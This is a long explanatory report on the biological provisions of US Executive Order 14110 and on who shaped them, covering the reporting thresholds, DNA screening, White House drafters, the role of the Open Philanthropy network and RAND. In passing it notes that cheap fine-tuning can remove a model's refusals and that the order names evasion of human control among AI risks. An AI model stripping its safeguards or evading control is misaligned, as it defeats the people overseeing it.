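# Who shaped the biological provisions of US Executive Order 14110

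## What did the order say about biology?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long, and most of it does not concern biology. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies, on subjects including visas, civil rights and patents. The biological provisions are almost entirely in section 4, on safety and security. They include a requirement that AI companies report certain tests concerning biological weapons,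 a much lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences, and a screening scheme for made-to-order DNA.

These provisions reflected worries about two different kinds of AI, which CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished in a commentary on the order. A malicious person might use a chatbot to gather information and plan an attack, or might use a biological design tool. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that predict or design biological molecules or systems. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These tools speed up ordinary research, but CSET worried that someone could also use one to design a new toxin or pathogen, or to alter a dangerous sequence just enough for a safety check to miss it.

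### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, chiefly to federal officials, and is not a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a requirement in an order has the force of law only if the president's power to impose it comes from the Constitution or from Congress. So a president can tell the Secretary of Commerce to write a guideline by July, but generally needs authority from an existing law to require anything of a private company.

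Order 14110's definition of "agency" left out the independent regulatory agencies, which the order could only encourage to act. Section 13 made every instruction subject to existing law and to the money Congress had provided, and it gave nobody a right to sue the government for failing to carry out the order.

Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, describes how orders are usually written, relying partly on a scholar's interviews with former officials. Someone in an agency or elsewhere in the executive branch writes a first draft. The White House Office of Management and Budget circulates it to interested agencies, which argue over the wording, commonly through at least three drafts. Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and the White House staff secretary makes sure that the relevant offices around the president support it. Presidents seldom work on the wording directly. Order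 14110 probably followed this procedure in 2023, but that is not certain, because some important orders have skipped parts of it without legal consequence. The law requires publication of the signed order, but not of the drafts.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model", the kind of AI that most of section 4 is about. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from patterns in the data, without human labels), and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It must be applicable across a wide range of contexts, and it must perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

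The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first, which covers biology, is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other two are powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Because the first example concerns non-experts, a model that let a skilled virologist do something new would have to qualify under the general wording about serious risk, which is broad enough to include it.

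A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained why in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), in which several experts annotated the order for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training costing a few hundred dollars can remove the refusals. Scharre also called all three of the listed risks "somewhat speculative", though early signs of the abilities had appeared in the best models of the time.

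The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" imposes no obligations by itself, but it determines who is covered by the clauses that use it. The definition fits biological design tools badly. A model trained only on protein sequences has not been trained on broad data, is of little use outside biology, and may have far fewer than ten billion parameters.

### Testing: section 4.1

Section 4.1(a) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body within the Department of Commerce, 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development. This included launching an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, with a focus on harmful ones in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system produce harmful or unintended results.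 These requirements were binding on NIST, but the "consensus industry standards" that the order aimed to promote were voluntary for companies.

Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy the same 270 days to plan AI evaluation tools and testbeds, and to carry out the plan as far as the law and available funds allowed. At a minimum, the department had to develop tools to assess whether a model's outputs might pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats, and guardrails against those threats. The Secretary was to consult private AI laboratories, academics, civil society and outside evaluators "as appropriate", which left the choice to the Secretary. The clause did not require developers to submit models for testing.

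### Reporting: section 4.2

Section 4.2(a) did apply to private companies, so it needed a basis in statute. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports under the Defense Production Act. Commerce set out the legal reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Among other things, the Act lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to study whether American industry can support the national defence. The department argued that AI models were becoming part of military equipment, and that the defence industry also had to be ready for adversaries who might use them to develop weapons.

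The order required companies developing, or intending to develop, potential dual-use foundation models to report on their training activities, on who held the finished model's weights (its learned parameters) and how those weights were protected, and on red-team results. The biological clause is in the red-team requirement, section 4.2(a)(i)(C). Red-team results were eventually to follow NIST's testing guidance. Until that guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any red-teaming it had done on whether its model lowered the barrier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The interim requirement also covered software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which are included in the order's definition of dual-use foundation models.

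Under the interim duty, a company that had run no biological tests had no biological results to report. A bad result also did not block a release. Scharre pointed out in the CNAS annotations that the order required no approval before deployment and did not specify what would happen if the government found a company's precautions inadequate.

Section 4.2(b) left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for which models counted, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. It also supplied default figures to use in the meantime. These are stated in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications and additions, used to adjust a model's parameters during training. This total is a rough stand-in for how capable the model will be. It is different from a computer's speed, which is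 measured in operations per second.

The default threshold was more than 10^26 operations for models in general and more than 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". According to Scharre, leaked information indicated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took around 2 × 10^25 operations. The general threshold was therefore about five times higher than GPT-4's total, and the biological threshold was about 200 times lower. Administration officials had said that they meant the general threshold to catch future systems, not existing ones.

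The difference can also be expressed as running time on a large computing cluster, for which the order set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Tim Fist, also writing for CNAS, calculated that such a cluster, running at a typical 30 per cent of capacity, would need about 40 days to reach 10^26 operations. At the same rate, it would reach 10^23 in just under an hour.

Nothing in the order explains the choice of 10^23, and the figure's origin is unclear. Fist said the separate biological threshold was an attempt to catch "narrow" models built for one field, which Fist thought were a clear near-term route to serious harm. As evidence, Fist cited a well-known drug-discovery experiment, which Kuiken (2023) also describes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*. Researchers retrained a drug-development model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and in less than six hours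 it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The experiment supports the general point about narrow models, but it fits this clause poorly because VX is a small chemical, not a biological sequence. The 10^23 threshold would probably not have applied to a model trained on such molecules.

The drafting of the reporting rules is also inconsistent. The duty in 4.2(a) falls on developers of potential dual-use foundation models, which are broad by definition, while the default in 4.2(b) covers "any model" above the stated figures. The most natural reading is that the drafters wanted large biological models reported whether or not they met the definition in 3(k), but they did not say so there.

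The Commerce Department was slower to act on the biological threshold than on the general one. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which was in charge of the reporting, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would have turned the survey into quarterly reporting for training runs above 10^26 operations. It said in the Federal Register notice that it would cover biological models above 10^23 operations in "a separate survey". In the same notice, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. It also defined "company" to include universities and research centres, which would matter a good deal if it applied the same definition to biology.

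### Studies: section 4.4(a)

Section 4.4 deals with AI and CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Its first half commissioned two pieces of research.

The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how AI might help to counter them. The Secretary was to consult experts from the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academia and third-party model evaluators, and then report to the president. The report had to assess which types of model posed CBRN risks and recommend ways of regulating or overseeing their training, deployment, publication or use. It could only make recommendations, so any regulation would have needed a further decision and its own legal basis.

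The order gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private bodies that advise the government on science, for a study of AI and biosecurity. The study was to cover how AI can raise biosecurity risks, "including risks from generative AI models trained on biological data", and how it can lower them. It also had to consider whether training generative models on biological datasets that the government owns, hosts or pays for creates a security problem, especially when the data concern pathogens or "omics" (the order's term for the biomolecules that make up a cell). The clause set no deadline for finishing the study and imposed no duty on anyone outside government.

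### DNA synthesis screening: section 4.4(b)

A digital design for a virus or toxin is harmless until someone makes it, which usually starts with DNA. Researchers routinely order custom DNA by mail from commercial providers. Some viruses can be rebuilt entirely from their DNA or RNA, so these companies are a natural place to screen orders.

Nucleic acid synthesis screening has two parts. The provider compares each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones, known as sequences of concern. It also verifies who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order, which is called customer screening. Both parts can fail. As CSET observed, any list of dangerous sequences is likely to be incomplete, and a capable person can get around it. Section 4.4(b) of the order opens by stating that AI's capabilities could "substantially" increase the risk of misuse of synthetic nucleic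 acids.

Before the order, screening was voluntary for American providers, and its long policy history is largely separate from AI's. Section 4.4(b)(i) gave the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to establish a framework, in consultation with the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and six department heads. The framework was meant "to encourage" providers to adopt comprehensive, scalable and verifiable screening. The framework had to include criteria for identifying risky sequences, methods for screening orders and customers, and a process for reporting suspicious activity to the authorities.

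The clause does not require DNA companies to screen. Two paragraphs later, 4.4(b)(iii) places a requirement on the agencies that fund life-sciences research. Within 180 days of the framework's publication, they all had to make it a condition of funding that researchers obtain synthetic nucleic acids only from providers that adhere to the framework. The government can attach conditions to its own money without a new law. A provider that declined to screen would have broken no rule, but it would have lost its federally funded customers.

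OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* followed on 29 April 2024, and OSTP expected that other research funders might adopt its requirements too. The framework relied on providers' own statements that they complied. The Center for Health Security's *For Customers*, a guide for buyers, told federally funded researchers to look for such a statement on a provider's website or ask for one. The requirements also covered makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. The order itself names only providers and manufacturers of synthetic nucleic acids and does not mention the machines.

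CSET called the scheme a "screening mandate", which is a fair description of what federal grantees faced but too strong for the companies. It also noted that the condition would cover most of the legitimate market, because federal money supports most biological research, but would not apply to a lone attacker spending private money. CSET argued that closing this gap would take legislation.

The order also required NIST to start working with industry on technical specifications for screening, secure handling of databases of dangerous sequences, and ways to check that providers conformed. These were for "possible use" by providers, so they too were voluntary. Homeland Security had to develop a way to stress-test the screening systems and report the results every year.

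### Federal data: section 4.7

The last section 4 clause on biology concerns the government's own data. A dataset that is harmless alone may become dangerous when combined with others, and AI training is one way to combine them. The order gave the Chief Data Officer Council, a body of federal data officials, 270 days to write initial guidelines for security reviews, including reviews of whether releasing federal data could help someone develop CBRN weapons. Agencies then had 180 days to review everything in their data inventories and address the most serious risks.

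The clause on federal data bound only agencies, although scientists could still have lost access to a public database they relied on if an agency withdrew it. Congress had already passed a law to open up federal data, and the clause told officials to keep pursuing that goal. Harris and Jaikaran calculated that the agency reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after the order was revoked.

The order barely mentions biology as a danger outside section 4. Section 2(a) lists biotechnology among the areas where AI's security risks are most pressing. Section 8(b) required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to consider any risks identified through the work under section 4 when planning how to regulate AI in drug development.

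### What the order called biological models

The order never uses the phrase "biological design tools", although biosecurity specialists, including CSET, were using it by then. It has no single term for these models, describing them as trained "using primarily biological sequence data" in section 4.2(b) and as "generative AI models trained on biological data" in section 4.4(a).

These descriptions differ in scope. Sequences are only one kind of biological data; Kuiken also lists molecular structures, images and measurements over time as data that AI tools can learn from. A model trained mainly on protein structures would fall within the National Academies' study but, on a literal reading, outside the reporting threshold. The study's description is also limited by the word "generative", which the order reserves for models that create new content resembling their training data. That excludes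 biological tools that only make predictions. Section 3 defines neither "biological sequence data" nor "primarily". A search for the source of the reporting clause therefore needs to cover earlier documents about sequence data and computing thresholds, not only the many warnings about biological design tools.

### Evidence of who shaped a clause

An executive order doesn't list its authors, so tracing one of these clauses requires several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others. The strongest is an official's acknowledgement of having written a passage, or a surviving record that shows who did. A recorded briefing or meeting is good evidence that someone's views reached the White House, but it doesn't show whether anyone there acted on them.

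A match between the order and an earlier published proposal is stronger evidence of influence when the shared wording is unusual. If a paper from before October 2023 proposed 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, the match would probably not be a coincidence, although both texts might have drawn on a third source. A recommendation that DNA companies screen their orders proves very little, because experts had been making it for nearly two decades.

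Organisations also claim credit for themselves. They are sometimes right and may know things that no public record shows, but they have funders and reputations to think of, so their claims need independent support.

The order gave the National Academies a study to carry out, directed the Department of Energy to build tools, and directed Homeland Security to consult private AI laboratories. These assignments show only that the drafters thought each body suited to the work, not that it helped to shape the text, though each may have done so.

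## Who inside the White House wrote the order?

Bruce Reed, a White House deputy chief of staff, led the work on Order 14110 in 2023. Press reports and official statements name several people who worked on it with him, but they do not identify who wrote the biological clauses. The most likely candidates are the biosecurity specialists on the White House staff, but very little about their role is public.

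### How the drafting worked in 2023

Three White House offices that coordinate policy across the departments had a stake in AI: the National Security Council (NSC), the National Economic Council and OSTP, the science office. Reed brought them together. According to Politico's *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile published in November 2023, he chaired a meeting solely about AI that was scheduled three times a week in the Roosevelt Room. The regulars included Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, Lael Brainard, who ran the economic council, and Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, also took part, and her department later got the job of collecting companies' reports.

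The security officials in this group worried about Chinese and Russian military uses of AI, while the economic officials feared that regulation would stifle American companies. After the meetings, a clause would normally have gone to the agencies for comment and to the Justice Department's lawyers, but Politico described only the meetings.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, has since talked about how slow this kind of work is, though he was speaking mainly about export controls on computer chips. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he recalled arriving in government with the idea that someone "just makes a decision and then it all happens". After he made an argument in one meeting, a colleague told him that he had worked out the theory, but the others were there to deal with practice. He said the skill he most lacked in 2021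 was knowing how to run meetings and build a coalition of agencies.

President Biden mostly set priorities and approved the result. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) described two Cabinet discussions of AI and two meetings of his science advisory council about it. On 26 October, four days before the signing, Biden went through the order with his aides in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and took 70. He had also told his Cabinet to study how to classify the power of new AI models, according to Politico, and the order's computing thresholds are one way to do that. At a Cabinet meeting that summer, members tried out ChatGPT, and one of them asked it to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do. This suggests that people at the top of the government already had the danger in mind, but it doesn't show who chose the wording.

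People outside government could send in proposals or give briefings, but an official had to put the words into the draft and defend them when another agency objected. This was true even of Barack Obama. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), an ABC News report, cited aides as saying that the former president had helped to draft the policy. According to NBC News, Biden had asked Obama to work with his team, and through the summer and autumn Obama offered input to Sullivan, Reed and Jeff Zients, the chief of staff. So "helped draft" seems to have meant advising three officials, and other claims to have helped draft the order may mean no more than that.

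### Reed, Kelly and Buchanan

Reed had spent his career in Democratic domestic policy and had become a critic of the technology industry. He helped write California's 2018 privacy law and worked for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. AI's effect on trust troubled him most, and he told Politico that voice cloning kept him up at night. He acknowledged that the White House worried about do-it-yourself bioweapons but added, "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". As leader of the effort, he must have accepted the biological clauses, but nothing in the profile suggests he supplied their content.

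Elizabeth Kelly of the National Economic Council is the official whom published sources come closest to naming as a drafter. NIST's *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* repeats the magazine's description of her as "one of the lead drafters" of the order. An administration official told TIME that Kelly had worked on it from the beginning. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kelly called herself one of the order's driving forces.

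The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of Kelly's next job, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* (2024), was more specific. It credited her with driving the order's "domestic components" and listed competition, privacy, workers and consumers, but not biological weapons or DNA. Kelly may have worked on the biological clauses, but "lead drafter" is poor evidence that she did, because the order covers so many subjects.

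Buchanan has said more in public about the biological provisions than either of them. He was a Georgetown professor who specialised in AI and cybersecurity. He joined the White House in 2021, worked on technology at the NSC, and became special adviser for AI in June 2023. The Berkman Klein Center's biographical page, *Ben Buchanan*, describes him as responsible for coordinating the administration's actions on AI.

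Buchanan explained the reporting rules while still in office, in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024). He said the government was using the Defense Production Act to make sure that companies were "actually doing the safety tests". That is a little stronger than the order's text, which required companies to report test results but not to run the tests. He also said that the coming federal guidance would cover how to check that a system does not increase biological weapons risks, and that the government would base its questions to companies on that guidance.

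After he had left, Buchanan justified the policy to ChinaTalk by arguing that a core purpose of government is to manage unlikely but severe risks that nobody else has an incentive to address. Bioterrorism was one of his two examples. He thought the reporting rules placed little burden on companies, and cited one chief executive's estimate that compliance took about one employee-day a year. He also said that the government has biological expertise that AI companies lack, and that the companies had been the first to point this out and had wanted a lot of help. That was why, he said, the administration created bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, the testing body within NIST that Kelly later led. His account is first-hand evidence that requests from companies affected how the government organised biological testing, but it doesn't show that a company proposed any wording.

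Two other remarks by Buchanan are weak evidence about the section's origins. At a public event in December 2024, a questioner told Buchanan that the administration's AI documents read as if different governments had produced them. He replied that they were "written by the same people", according to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). But he then credited one of the documents, the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, to Alondra Nelson and the OSTP team, so he can't have meant it literally. In 2026 he told CBS News that the order had "a long section on bio", as AlterNet reported, and said that AI was now outperforming PhD-level virologists on virology questions. That comparison concerns models available in 2026, so it may explain why Buchanan still defends the section, but not what persuaded officials to write it three years earlier.

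Throughout the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan says "we" when he discusses the administration's decisions, which fits the job of a coordinator. He does not claim in the interview to have written the biological clauses himself.

### OSTP and the biosecurity staff

Prabhakar is a physicist who had run the Defense Department's advanced research agency and worked as a venture capitalist. Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming 'fast'* (2023), an interview from two months before the signing, introduced her as one of the experts Biden went to with his questions about AI. Her office, OSTP, later issued the DNA screening framework the order called for.

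That shows that OSTP carried out the screening clause, but not that OSTP wrote it. Still, its director sat in Reed's meetings, and the clause assigned the work to that director, so OSTP probably at least reviewed the text and may well have drafted it.

The case for the biosecurity specialists also rests on inference. Much of Section 4.4 is technical, including its references to pathogen datasets, "omics" data, databases of dangerous sequences and conformity checks on DNA providers. Reed's background was in domestic policy, Kelly's in law and economic policy, and Buchanan's in cybersecurity and AI. Someone who knew the biology very likely supplied that material, and the White House had such people on its staff.

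It is unclear how many people worked on the White House biosecurity team in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post report from August 2026, cites three former officials as saying that the team had up to 30 people by the end of Biden's term. The team coordinated the many agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific guidance to senior officials. Biden's term ended more than a year after the order was signed, so the team may have been smaller when the order was being drafted. The article quotes two scientists and doctors who served in Biden's White House, David Relman and Paul Friedrichs, about pandemic preparedness and later staff cuts, but does not connect either of them with the order.

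Tarun Chhabra is the senior NSC official whose job most clearly combined AI and biotechnology. From 2021 to 2025 he coordinated the council's work on technology and national security, including AI and advanced biotechnologies, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. That biography lists him as the lead on export controls, investment controls and data security but does not mention Order 14110. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the group that had worked on chip controls later did "something similar" for biology and biological equipment, but he was talking about finding other technologies that deserved similar treatment, not about the order's clauses.

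### The personnel documents of April 2026

Much of the later argument over who wrote the order has been about money and centres on Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long been concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and engineered diseases. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

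In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published government records about Jason Matheny that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Matheny, who had been the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he hired Buchanan from CSET to help the administration develop its AI policy.

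Buchanan worked at the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and other outside organizations. As is usual in these arrangements, his home employer, Georgetown, kept paying his salary and benefits. The federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. On this evidence, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for his White House work.

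The connection with Open Philanthropy is less direct. The foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the government. According to the Examiner, his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, and he transferred it to his charity that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

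Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had already made the general complaint in 2024, in letters to federal agencies that named Moskovitz. He argued that fellows hired under the personnel act might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and that large AI companies were in effect influencing the administration "from the inside".

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had spent his whole career working for American rather than Chinese leadership in AI, and for technology that people could safely trust. He said it had been an honour to take leave from his professorship to pursue this in the White House. He said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff. He also said that Congress had passed the personnel act to bring technical academics into government to work on pressing problems, that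 both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts, and that he was proud to be one of them.

### The fellowships

Open Philanthropy also paid more directly for people to work in government. In 2022 it in effect created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Horizon paid their salaries while they worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico described the arrangement in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in October 2023, shortly before Biden signed the order.

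Current and former Horizon fellows were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Each of those departments has a role in the biological provisions, so influence was possible. But the article was mostly about Congress, and it did not identify any fellow who worked in the White House or had a connection to the order.

Both organisations denied steering policy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or select applicants for their belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had taken no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. However, Politico found a foundation document from August 2022 which said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological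 diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Besides CSET, the foundation funded RAND, which Matheny now runs, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), including a 2020 grant for the work of Paul Scharre, who later annotated the order. Some of the best-informed outside commentary on the biological provisions therefore comes from organisations with the same funder. CSET told Politico that it kept complete independence over its research and recommendations. CNAS said that it took no institutional positions on policy.

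Critics thought this money was distorting the debate. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to far-off catastrophes would lead lawmakers to neglect present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought Open Philanthropy's experts might help bring in government licences for advanced AI, which would protect the leading companies from competition.

### From funding to text

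Showing that this money shaped a biological clause would require evidence that someone it had supported worked on that clause, and that the person's funding or connections affected the wording. Buchanan comes closest to meeting the first condition, because he had come from a centre that Open Philanthropy funded and he coordinated AI policy while the order was being prepared. But the records in the Examiner's article concern his hiring, not any drafting. The article's main example of his influence is the restriction of chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. The article does not discuss DNA synthesis, biological models or the reporting of weapons tests.

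Matheny left the White House in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release and sixteen months before Biden signed the order. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that AI competition should focus on computing power rather than data. Anthropic did not yet exist, so Moskovitz's investment in it cannot explain that view. Open Philanthropy was already funding CSET by then, and it may have chosen to support a centre whose researchers held such views. The Examiner similarly wrote that donors often back people who already agree with them, but that this can still give wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates.

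The order's content also fits poorly with the strongest version of the charge. Licensing was the policy critics most associated with the network, but the order contained no licensing scheme. Not all of the supposed beneficiaries wanted one, either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023. Reed, who led the work, had come from Common Sense Media, a group with different concerns.

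It is much more plausible that Open Philanthropy influenced the order indirectly. By 2023 it had spent several years funding research on catastrophic risks and helping people interested in those risks get policy jobs. This probably made it easier for officials to find experts who took AI-assisted biological weapons seriously, and harder for anyone to dismiss the subject as science fiction. This effect would apply to all of section 4 and would not explain why one clause took the form it did. DNA screening in particular had been a standard proposal among biosecurity experts long before CSET opened in 2019.

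### Later jobs at AI companies

Several of the officials have since joined or advised Anthropic. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reported that Kelly joined in March 2025 and that the company had also hired Chhabra. Chhabra leads its national security policy, and Kelly became head of "beneficial deployments". Buchanan is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University and told ChinaTalk that he does some advising for Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies.

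David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, treated such moves as telling. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) reported that in March 2026 he endorsed a claim that the Biden administration had tried to centralise control of AI, and added, "And guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work".

More former senior Biden officials went to OpenAI than to Anthropic. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the industry, counted more than 100 at AI firms in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The group explained in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) that its count included venture capital firms and consultancies with AI clients, and officials from any part of the executive branch. Most of those officials may not have worked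 on the order. Pirate Wires looked at 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the prominent ones had gone to universities and think tanks. Reed returned to Common Sense Media, according to the organisation's announcement.

A job that began in 2025 could have influenced a clause written in 2023 only if someone who worked on the clause was already hoping for such a job. Evidence of that would have to date from before the signing, such as a job offer or a record of negotiations, and neither Sacks nor the watchdog group produced any. The moves also have ordinary explanations. AI companies want people who understand the government, and officials who worry about AI risks may prefer an employer that says it shares their worry.

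Buchanan's advisory work now gives him a financial connection to a company with an interest in AI policy, which affects how much weight to give his recent interviews. His account of the reporting rules, at least, has stayed much the same. In June 2024, when he still worked for the president, he was already describing them as a way to get safety test results from companies, with biological weapons as an example.

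## How much of the order came from RAND?

RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has acknowledged that its researchers provided analysis for Order 14110. No other outside group has a better-documented claim to have shaped the text. RAND's claim is fairly strong for the rules on reporting large AI models and computing clusters, but much weaker for the biological clauses.

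### Matheny and Alstott

Jason Matheny, who had hired Buchanan into the White House, became RAND's president in July 2022. Until then he had led White House policy on technology and national security at the NSC and OSTP, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a career summary for a congressional hearing. Earlier he had directed IARPA, which develops advanced technologies for the US intelligence services.

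Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had followed a similar route. He managed research programmes at IARPA, in fields including AI and biosecurity, and then held posts at OSTP and the NSC. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, the chair introduced him as an expert for the National Science Foundation as well, according to the official record (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). He may therefore have had a formal government role while the White House was drafting the order, though nothing connects that role with the drafting.

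RAND also had ties to the government that did not depend on either man. Matheny (2023) told senators in his March testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, that RAND ran four federally funded research centres, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Department of Defense. Section 4.4 of the order later gave tasks to both departments. It would have been normal for either department or the White House to ask RAND for help.

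### Politico's report

Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported on RAND's involvement in mid-December 2023. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), a Politico newsletter interview with him, summarises his findings. He found that RAND staff had shaped parts of the order, and that some of them had come from the Biden administration the year before. He had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which other RAND employees expressed concern about the organisation's work on AI.

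Those employees worried about money from Open Philanthropy and feared that RAND had become a vehicle for the ideas of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out where their money and effort will do the most good. Many of its members give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. The recording is good evidence that employees were uneasy, but their unease doesn't show which parts of the order RAND wrote.

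Politico's most important claim, as Senator Ted Cruz later described it in a letter, was that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. The drafts could have supplied wording for the order, but they don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't compare them with the signed text. It's also unclear whether "substantial" meant most of section 4 or a few detailed clauses.

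RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organisation's job was to research important topics and share its findings with policymakers. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reported his reply and added that RAND's work had included "drafting the final documents". This claim goes further than the other accounts and is probably a loose paraphrase, since the White House decides the final wording of an executive order.

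According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson also described the work as providing initial recommendations for some of the provisions, which he thought was an attempt to minimise it. But an AI researcher who spoke to Politico, as quoted by the opinion site Liberty Nation, said that being "the initial recommender for key provisions" had taken RAND beyond technical assistance and made it an "influence operation". On this view, giving officials a policy matters more than helping them write down one they have already chosen, so RAND's more modest-sounding description may be the more significant one, if it is accurate.

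### Cruz's letter and RAND's answer

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 in a letter that the committee released (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted", days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it. Cruz himself concluded that RAND had an "outsized role" and that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress.

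Most of Cruz's letter is about free speech. He argued that RAND had supported government efforts to censor social media, and that the order would extend those efforts to AI. He did not mention biological weapons or DNA in this argument. He also overstated the reporting rules, saying they covered every company that develops an AI model or even considers developing one.

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone on its staff who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). Full answers would have settled much of the question, but RAND does not appear to have published any. Cruz could not compel it to reply because his party was then in the minority.

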